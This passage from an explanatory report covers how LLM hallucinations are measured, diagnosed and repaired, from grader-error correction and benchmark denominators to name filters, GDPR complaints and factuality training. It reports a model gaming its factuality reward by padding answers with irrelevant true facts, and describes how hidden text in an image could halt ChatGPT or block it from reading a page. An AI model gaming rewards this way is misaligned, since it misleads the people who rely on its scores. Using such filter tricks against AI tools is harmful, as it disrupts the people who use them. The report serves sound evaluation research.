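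Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent challenge existing verdicts and supply evidence, and asked the specialists to decide which side had the better case. After four rounds, the specialists judged 90.9 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Some of this gain probably came from the agents, which became more capable each round. Still, the result is a good reason to send a person the evidence on both sides of a dispute instead of the claim alone.

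### OpenAI's results for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported error rates for answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grader with web access looked for major and minor errors. To validate the grader, people independently judged claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75 percent of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

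That makes the grader look better than the 75 percent suggests, but OpenAI was judging its own grader. It also doesn't report how many errors the grader missed or how many correct claims it flagged, and both affect the results. OpenAI published these figures for the two GPT-5 models and the models they replaced:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
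|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The validation result is hard to reconcile with this table if people checked an ordinary mix of claims. The grader found errors in at most 12.9 percent of any model's claims. Even if people had accepted every claim the grader flagged, a 25 percent disagreement rate would require them to have rejected at least another 12 percent of all claims, which the grader had accepted. That would not fit well with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than people did. More likely, the validation sample had unusually many flagged claims, but OpenAI does not describe how it chose the sample.

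The number of correct claims per answer helps show whether a model lowered its response-level rate just by writing less. If 1 percent of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 18 percent of answers with 20 claims contain an error, compared with about 10 percent of answers with ten claims. Conversely, The Decoder reports that models that reasoned for longer on HalluHard wrote more detailed answers, which gave them more room for error.

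Shorter answers explain little of GPT-5's improvement over o3, according to a rough estimate from OpenAI's figures. Dividing the number of correct claims per answer by the share of claims that were correct gives about 8.8 claims per answer for o3 and 7.5 for gpt-5-thinking. If o3 had made 7.5 claims per answer with the same risk of a major error in each, the share of its answers with a major error would have fallen from 22 to about 19 percent. The actual share for gpt-5-thinking was 4.8 percent.

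Having fewer claims per answer explains more of the fall in the response-level rate for the faster model. Answers averaged about 7.8 claims for GPT-4o and 6.5 for gpt-5-main. By the same calculation, that difference alone would have lowered the response-level rate from 20.6 to about 17.5 percent, roughly a third of the fall to 11.6 percent. Both estimates assume that errors are independent.

A model can raise its count of correct claims by adding true but irrelevant statements. When Amatya and colleagues removed such statements from long answers, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. These figures probably overstate the effect, since the filter also removed many claims that people considered relevant.

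### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often the grader is wrong can correct the error rate it produces. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the grader marks as wrong. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it marks as correct. The observed error rate includes the wrong claims it caught and the correct claims it flagged by mistake:

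observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and it marks 12 percent of claims as wrong. The true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3 percent. In 1,000 claims, about 93 would be wrong, and the grader would catch 75 of them. It would also flag about 45 of the 907 correct claims, for a total of 120 flagged.

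*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It is well known in epidemiology, where disease tests also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders. The auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of cases that both people and the grader have labelled. Both papers estimate the share of correct answers instead of wrong ones, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity but gives the same result.

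The correction can be large. In *Beyond Case Law*, people judged 28 percent of the legal answers to be wrong, while the grader failed 37.9 percent. The grader's sensitivity was about 97 percent and its specificity 85 percent. If this grader checked a much better model that was wrong only 2 percent of the time, the measured error rate would be about 17 percent, and almost nine in ten of those errors would be false alarms.

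When errors are rare, specificity matters most. OpenAI's grader found errors in 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims. With a specificity of 95 percent, it would have flagged about 5 percent even if every claim had been correct, so its specificity on these claims must have been higher. The low rate doesn't show that the grader's sensitivity was high, because a grader that missed most errors would also report a low rate.

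The correction works poorly with a weak grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces the problem to the formula's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If both are 60 percent, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

The paper also warns against using one calibration set for two different models. Suppose both models have a true error rate of 9.3 percent, but the newer one writes more plainly and the grader's specificity on its answers is 97 percent instead of 95. The observed error rates will be 12 percent for the old model and 10.2 percent for the new one. Correcting both with the old model's calibration gives 9.3 and 6.9 percent, which makes the false improvement look bigger. A developer can avoid this by having people label answers from each model it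 compares.

### Screening without a search

Checking every claim against evidence takes a lot of work, so auditors can first look for signs that a model was guessing. The simplest way is to ask the same question several times. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, an auditor could tell that at least two were wrong without looking up the real date.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Software, often another language model, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Warsaw" and "the Polish capital" count as the same answer. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the groups. Ten answers that agree have an entropy of zero. If they split into groups of four, three, two and one, the entropy is about 1.85, which suggests that the model has not learned the answer.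 Amatya and colleagues describe a training method called FAITH that uses semantic entropy and a simpler measure of consistency to estimate whether a model has learned an answer.

Anyone with black-box access can compare repeated answers or group them to calculate semantic entropy. Some versions of semantic entropy also use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which a product may not show.

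Both methods miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Asked who the prime minister is, a model trained before Andy Burnham took office and answering without web search might name Keir Starmer in all ten attempts. The answers would agree, so the entropy would be zero. A common misconception in the training data could have the same effect. Disagreement can also be harmless, since a model asked to name a novel by Dickens could give ten different correct answers.

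A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on answers already labelled right or wrong, and it learns which activation patterns tend to accompany errors. It can then score a single answer without repeating the question. Developers can use probes on their own models, but outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes the weights or gives them special access.

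A probe might catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, if the model's activations differ from those for true answers. But if the model learned the falsehood the same way it learned true facts, there may be no difference to detect. A probe can also learn the mistakes of whoever labelled its training examples.

These methods help an auditor decide which claims to check first, but none of them can establish that a claim is false. The auditor should also check a random sample of the claims that passed the screening, because false claims that the model makes consistently will be among them.

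### What the rate is a share of

Even when every verdict is correct, an error rate depends on what the auditor divides by. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience*, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, shows how much difference this makes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave each model 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without web search, and told it to answer only if confident. A grader marked each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, whose correct value was 24.8, "25" was partially correct and "28.0" was incorrect.

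The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer errors. Take two hypothetical models that each face 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, as a share of all questions | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
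|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
| Newer model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |

The newer model gives ten fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is higher because it abstains on a smaller share of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.5, a separate model from GPT-5.5 Instant. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark in April 2026, at 57 percent. Its hallucination rate was 86 percent, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That rate covers only the 43 percent of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of all the questions.

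That is still worse than its rivals. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Calculating from the published index scores and hallucination rates gives an error rate across all questions of about 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 22 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

OpenAI nevertheless reported that GPT-5.5 was more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, its individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, and factual errors in its answers fell by 3 percent. The two figures could differ because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer.

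OpenAI and Artificial Analysis could both be right. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with an older model on real conversations. Artificial Analysis compared it with competitors on AA-Omniscience, a test of expert questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. A model that answers more questions correctly than its predecessor but rarely abstains could improve on OpenAI's test and still do badly on AA-Omniscience.

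OpenAI's results for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how the choice of denominator changes the hallucination rate. Without web search, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 40 percent, apparently as a share of all questions. By the AA-Omniscience formula, its rate would be 40 ÷ 45, or 89 percent. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly but was wrong on only 26 percent, because it abstained on about half the questions. Its rate by the same formula would be 33 percent.

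A model with a low hallucination rate is not necessarily useful, because it can achieve that rate by declining almost every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few. On the September 2026 results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest Omniscience Index, at 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent.

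Scores from before late October 2026 are not directly comparable with newer ones. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the benchmark. It had removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected others and added new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions in the new version, all private. The company's overall ranking of models now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with twice as much weight on accuracy.

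Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version of the index with a score of 54. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, an article on a small news site, puts its hallucination rate at 4.2 percent, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. Voss writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but the rate's denominator excludes the questions it answered correctly. If both figures are right and the formulas have not changed, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 56 percent of the questions correctly and only about 2 percent wrongly. On the other 42 percent, it either abstained or gave a partially correct answer.

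## Finding the cause and repairing without retraining

Once auditors confirm that an answer is false, engineers have to find which part of the product caused it. They can often do this by asking the question again under different conditions. Many repairs leave the model's weights unchanged, so a company can make them without waiting for a new model.

### Rerunning the question

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a museum is free on Sundays, although the museum began charging in March. The engineers first save everything that may have influenced the answer: the whole conversation, the model snapshot, the system prompt, the date and any pages the chatbot retrieved. Then they ask the question at least ten times without changing anything. If the error occurs in 30 percent of answers, a single rerun has a 70 percent chance of missing it, but ten reruns have only a 3 percent chance.

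If the error never returns, a web page or the product may have changed since the user asked. The engineers can check by giving the model the saved pages. If the error returns, they change one condition at a time. They turn retrieval off to see what the model answers from its weights alone, then turn it back on and read the pages the model finds. They paste the museum's current price list into the conversation. Finally, they remove or reword parts of the system prompt.

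| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Wrong with retrieval, right without it; the retrieved page contains the error | Bad source |
| Wrong with retrieval, right without it; the retrieved page is correct | Misread source |
| The same wrong answer every time without retrieval, right with the price list | Missing or outdated knowledge |
| Different wrong answers without retrieval, right with the price list | Guessing |
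| Wrong even with the price list | Misread source |
| Right only after a change to the system prompt | Product setting |

A model that answers "free" every time without retrieval probably learned the old rule in training, while one that varies between "free", "£5" and "£12" is guessing. Supplying the price list would correct both models' answers about this museum, but the model that guesses here will probably guess about other museums too, so the engineers need a repair that makes it search or decline to answer more often.

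A model can also misread an accurate source, as Gemini did when it counted an extra day of small-boat arrivals. Replacing the source would have helped only if the new one made the dates clearer.

Product settings can cause errors in less obvious ways. The system prompt may contain an old date or require answers so short that they leave out a necessary caveat. The product may also have sent the question to a model that doesn't search the web.

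Ten runs per condition can reveal a large effect but not a moderate one. If the error appears in six of ten runs with the old system prompt and two of ten with a new one, the new prompt may not have helped at all, because a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in six even if the prompts were equally good. If the error appeared in 30 of 50 runs with the old prompt and 10 of 50 with the new one, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

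Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for these tests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated ChatGPT together with three provincial regulators, found that the model wrongly credited an academic with taking part in a research project and confidently repeated the claim when testers asked it for confirmation.

If the weights seem to be at fault, even the developer may be unable to find out why. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. The company could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that would not find everything the data contained about a person.

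There may also be no false document to find. In 2023 ChatGPT claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), he was the whistleblower who had exposed the wrongdoing. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a man whom the chatbot confused with the cases he had written about. Accurate articles that mention a name close to a crime could be enough to produce such errors.

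### Matching the repair to the cause

Six kinds of repair leave the weights unchanged. The speeds below are rough estimates, since companies rarely publish how long a repair took.

| Repair | Suits | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or exclude a source | Bad source | Hours to exclude; a correction depends on the publisher | Answers that use that source | Excluding a whole site also removes its accurate pages |
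| Force a search | Outdated knowledge, guessing | Days | Questions that trigger the search | Slower answers, and new bad sources |
| Change the system prompt | Product setting, guessing | Hours to days | Every conversation in that product | Unrelated answers may change |
| Check answers before showing them | Misread source, guessing | Weeks | Every answer checked | Delay, and loss of true statements |
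| Block an output | Urgent harm, whatever the cause | Hours to days | Names or phrases on a list | Legitimate answers disappear too |
| Withdraw a feature | Errors too widespread to block one by one | Hours | Everyone who uses the feature | Its correct answers disappear too |

Excluding a bad page is quick, but other sites may have copied the false claim. Correcting the page also helps people who read it directly, and outsiders can sometimes do it. Full Fact may have done something similar by publishing fact checks that chatbots could find. Neither helps if the model misreads the page, or if the search tool keeps using an old copy.

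There is some evidence that searching the web reduces errors. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-5-thinking, cited in the Canadian investigation, the model's hallucination rate when writing biographies was 3.7 percent without web access and 1 percent with it. On questions about concepts, the rate fell only from 1.1 to 0.7 percent. These tests covered notable people and well-documented subjects, so they provide little evidence of how well searching would work for someone with almost no presence online. Searching also exposes the model to planted falsehoods, which NewsGuard blamed for the chatbots' worse results in 2025.

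A change to the system prompt is easy to make, but its effects are hard to limit to the faulty answers. Telling the model to admit uncertainty might stop it guessing about museum prices, but it could also make the model abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. Engineers could instead put the correct price in the prompt. That works for a few important facts, but the model has to process them before every answer, and someone has to keep them up to date. Either change applies only to the company's own product, because other companies that use the model through the API write their own system prompts.

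A checking step uses a grader like those in an audit, but runs it before the user sees the answer. False alarms then become a serious problem. If the grader wrongly flags 5 percent of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag something in about 40 percent of entirely correct answers with ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Checking also takes time. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 could run three searches per claim, or up to 30 for a ten-claim answer. A company might therefore check only high-risk subjects such as medicine, or ask the model to reconsider a flagged claim instead of deleting it.

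### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it could not write the name David Mayer. 404 Media, a technology news site, found the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. If a user typed one of these names anywhere in a conversation, ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat. Asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result. That prompt contained the name only backwards, so the filter was probably checking ChatGPT's answers as well as users' messages.

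Brian Hood's name was also on the list, and may have been the first. He had threatened to sue OpenAI over the bribery claim, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica noticed the block on his name a few months later, and it was still in place in December 2024. The block stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but it also stopped ChatGPT from explaining that he had exposed the crime.

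Blocking a name has worse side effects when the name is common. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not get help sorting a class list. OpenAI lifted the block on that name within about a week and said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the other five names remained blocked.

Filters of this kind also let people disrupt the product. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on an image of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who hadn't noticed the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could use the same trick to stop ChatGPT reading a page.

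Willison (2024) noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the blocks affected only the consumer apps, not the API. The filter was part of the ChatGPT product, so it did not prevent the same false claims in other companies' products. Comparing the app with the API is therefore a useful diagnostic test, although the two may also differ in their system prompts, search tools and model snapshots.

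Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats. That fits Hood's case but doesn't explain the whole list. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he said he had not sued OpenAI and the company had never contacted him. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, but ChatGPT could write his name.

OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. This should do less damage than blocking a name, but it is probably harder to do well. A filter can find a name by matching letters, but a false claim can be worded in many ways.

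### Withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a Google model whose weights developers can download. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. According to TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, when someone asked whether US Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma generated a made-up accusation by a state trooper. It placed the events during an election campaign that it dated to 1987 instead of 1998, and provided links that supposedly supported the story.

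Blackburn published a letter to Google on 31 October 2025. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use the company had never intended.

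The removal was fast and required no diagnosis. It stopped people from getting false answers from Gemma on that site, but developers there also lost a model they may have been using for tasks unrelated to facts about people. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Gemma was still available through the API, and Google could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Anyone using the API or a downloaded copy could still have received the same false story.

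Diagnosing the cause would have helped Google choose between removing the model and making a narrower fix. Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025) notes that the question about Senator Blackburn was leading, and that AI Studio let users change settings in ways that could make falsehoods more likely. Engineers could have restored the default settings, asked a neutral question about Blackburn, and then tried the leading question with other senators' names. If Gemma had invented scandals about many of them, blocking Blackburn's name would have done little good.

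Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google again on 21 November, accusing it of failing to respond meaningfully to her concerns, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025).

### noyb's complaints and the right to rectification

Under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also applies in Norway, people can demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data about them, not just block or remove it. Article 5(1)(d) also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay.

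noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI under these rules. The first, in April 2024, concerned the birthday of Max Schrems, the group's founder. According to TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date, and OpenAI refused to correct or erase it, saying this was impossible. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* reports that the company said it could only block the use of the information on certain prompts.

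The second complaint concerns a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crimes and the sentence, but it gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. In its complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority, noyb (2025) wrote that OpenAI had sent Holmen a template response to his objection. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples), and also suggested a fine.

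OpenAI warns users that its output may not always be accurate. This is a weak answer to Holmen's complaint, because a general warning doesn't correct a specific false statement that someone has reported. But noyb goes too far in arguing that OpenAI thereby admits it cannot comply with the GDPR. The law requires every reasonable step, and a company can take such steps while acknowledging that errors will remain.

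Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, asks whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, the story about Holmen probably is personal data, because ChatGPT presented it as a real criminal case and mixed in true details. If a court decided that such statements are not personal data, the GDPR's accuracy rules would not apply to them.

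Neither complaint has led to a ruling. The Austrian authority first tried conciliation. According to noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI replied in June 2024 to Schrems's request for access to his data, but the answer still seemed incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and in January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026.

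The Irish commission also took over the Holmen case, despite noyb's argument that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work and that the company made its important decisions in the United States. The latest entry on noyb's page for the case dates from June 2025, and the status there was still pending in November 2026.

The commission has settled another complaint against OpenAI, from a person who wanted access to their data and objected to its use in training. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training runs. The commission asked the complainant whether this was satisfactory, got no reply, and closed the case in 2025. The complaint was not about a false statement, so it doesn't show whether the commission would accept a block in place of a correction.

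### Hiding a false statement and correcting it

A company can hide a false statement by stopping users from seeing it, or correct it by showing them a true one instead. An abstention falls somewhere between the two. If ChatGPT had answered that it didn't know Schrems's birthday, the answer would have been true but wouldn't have included the date. noyb might have accepted this, since it complained that ChatGPT gave wrong dates "instead of telling users that it doesn't have the necessary data".

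OpenAI uses both approaches. According to the Canadian investigators, when someone asks for a correction, OpenAI first verifies that the information relates to that person, then checks whether the model produces it. If the statement is false, the company may try fine-tuning. If that fails, it adds the person's verified information, such as their name, to a blocklist, and filters scan users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers for it.

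OpenAI has also added a way to make ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction, which can correct the answer without changing the model. Web search had already stopped ChatGPT from calling Holmen a murderer before noyb filed its complaint, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. When the technology site Neowin asked the same question for its article *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, the answer listed business owners called Arve Holmen and stated that it was unclear whether they were the same person. That answer is much better, but it could still lead a reader to confuse him with someone else.

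noyb maintains that the false information remains in OpenAI's system, and suspects that the data behind it is still in the training set. That may be a misunderstanding of the error. Jansen argues that a hallucination is newly generated content and not a copy of incorrect training data, so there may be no false record of Holmen to delete. The model could still have a tendency to invent a crime when someone asks about him, and OpenAI could test for that by asking the question many times with search turned off. If the murder story returned, the search would only be covering up a fault in the model. If the model said it didn't know, a change to the weights would no longer be needed to stop that story.

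The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that removing specific personal information from an existing model's weights is not currently feasible. The regulators found that OpenAI's original correction procedure broke Canadian law. The federal commissioner then accepted the forced search, together with the company's other measures, as an adequate way to correct what ChatGPT says about people. This conclusion relies heavily on OpenAI's account because the regulators did not assess the newer models themselves.

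The procedure also leaves out some people with a legitimate complaint. If someone has a common name and OpenAI cannot verify that a statement refers to them, it will neither correct nor block the statement. The regulators tried to find out what share of requesters OpenAI could link to the disputed information, but the company gave them no figures.

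## Correcting the model's weights

To remove a model's tendency to produce a false claim, the developer has to change the model's weights, usually by training it further. A block, a forced search or a new instruction leaves the tendency in place.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer trains on the errors that users report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists information from users among the model's training data. But it describes the conversations that users flagged for factual errors as a test set, and doesn't mention training on them.

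OpenAI and Anthropic may train on conversations that users have rated, but that doesn't show that either company uses the ratings to correct facts. OpenAI did tell the Canadian privacy regulators that it may fine-tune a model to correct a false statement about a person.

A developer has good reason to train on only some of the flagged conversations and keep the rest for testing, because a model trained on the exact test questions can score well by memorising the answers.

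Researchers have published much more detail about the methods, mostly from experiments on small models whose weights anyone can download. The earlier answer about Marie Curie can illustrate each method. It falsely claimed that she is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes (Linus Pauling also won two). The corrected version says that she is the only person to have won in two different sciences.

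### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a good answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make each word of that answer more probable. Training on the corrected sentence about Curie makes the model more likely to write it when someone asks who she was. Developers normally use thousands of examples because they want to change how the model answers factual questions in general.

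Fine-tuning a model on an answer written by an expert can increase hallucinations if the answer contains facts the model hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. One plausible explanation is that this trains the model to state facts it hasn't learned. For example, if the expert includes the name of Curie's first school and the model never learned it, fine-tuning trains the model to produce a name it could only have guessed. The model may then guess the schools of other people.

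A developer can reduce this risk by choosing the best of the model's own answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with a Llama model of 8 billion weights. They looked for suitable questions in WildChat, the public collection of chats, but a language model could not reliably pick out the factual ones. They had another model write 7,000 realistic questions instead, and set aside 3,000 of them for fine-tuning.

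The Llama model answered each of these questions ten times. VeriScore, the claim checker that uses web search, counted how many claims in each answer had support, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest share of supported claims. On six tests of long answers, fine-tuning raised the average share of supported claims from 45 to 55.9 percent. But the model also became less informative, as the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The researchers had also trained the model to reason before answering, which may account for some of the gain.

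### Preference training

While fine-tuning uses only good answers, preference training uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the better one. In 2023 Tian and colleagues applied it to factual errors, using FActScore to decide which answer in each pair was better. They trained and tested on questions from the same narrow subjects, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted the method to work on any factual question.

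To build a pair, Chen and colleagues again took ten answers to each question and scored their claims. They chose the two answers whose shares of supported claims differed most, provided the gap was more than 10 percentage points and the lengths differed by no more than 10 percent. If the checker finds no support for the radium claim, the original answer about Curie has five supported claims out of seven, or 71 percent. A version with the corrected sentence has six, or 86 percent. The gap is 14 points and the lengths are similar, so the pair qualifies.

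Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the limit on length, the better answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model could learn to write less.

The researchers trained on these pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₊ the better answer and *y*₋ the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy.

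At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the corrected Curie answer and halves that of the original, with β at 0.1, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other, so it also falls if both become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability drops faster. The model could then end up giving a third answer that nobody has checked.

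### Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

Researchers collect all the answers for preference training beforehand, but in the kind of reinforcement learning that Chen and colleagues used, the model writes new answers throughout training. Software gives each new answer a score, called a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The checker has to be fast, because training can't continue until it has scored the answers. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by checking many claims at once, but they needed 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone.

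Their main version of the reward has two parts. One is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. The other is a bonus of 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The researchers used groups of four. For the question about Curie, a group might look like this:

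| Answer | Supported claims | Accuracy score | Bonus | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the false claim | 5 of 7 | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| Corrected | 6 of 7 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.85 | +0.11 |
| Birthplace and birth year only | 2 of 2 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Padded with facts about radioactivity | 8 of 9 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.06 |

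Training would make the corrected and padded answers more likely and the other two less likely. Without the bonus, the padded answer would get the highest reward, although it gives the user less information about Curie. The two-fact answer would still get a higher reward than the original, which gives the user more correct information but also contains an error.

Chen and colleagues saw this kind of padding in an early experiment. When they asked the model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

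GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's. The results for the three methods, averaged over the six tests, are below.

| Training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

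DPO and reinforcement learning made the model about equally accurate, but GPT-4o chose the answers from reinforcement learning over the original model's 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent for DPO. Much of that difference came from the bonus. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the figure for reinforcement learning fell to 43.5 percent. DPO might have done better with pairs also chosen for relevance.

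These are large improvements for a small model, but they may not all be reductions in false statements, because VeriScore also rejects some true claims, as Amatya and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues used different underlying models for the checker in training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the model just learned one checker's quirks. They did not have people verify the results because of the cost.

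Reinforcement learning doesn't reduce hallucinations unless the reward covers them. Chen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025 that reason at length before answering. Their shares of supported claims were 10 and 13 percentage points lower than those of comparable models without such reasoning. The researchers suspect the developers mostly rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites other research that found a "hallucination tax" from reinforcement learning.

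### Rewards for saying more

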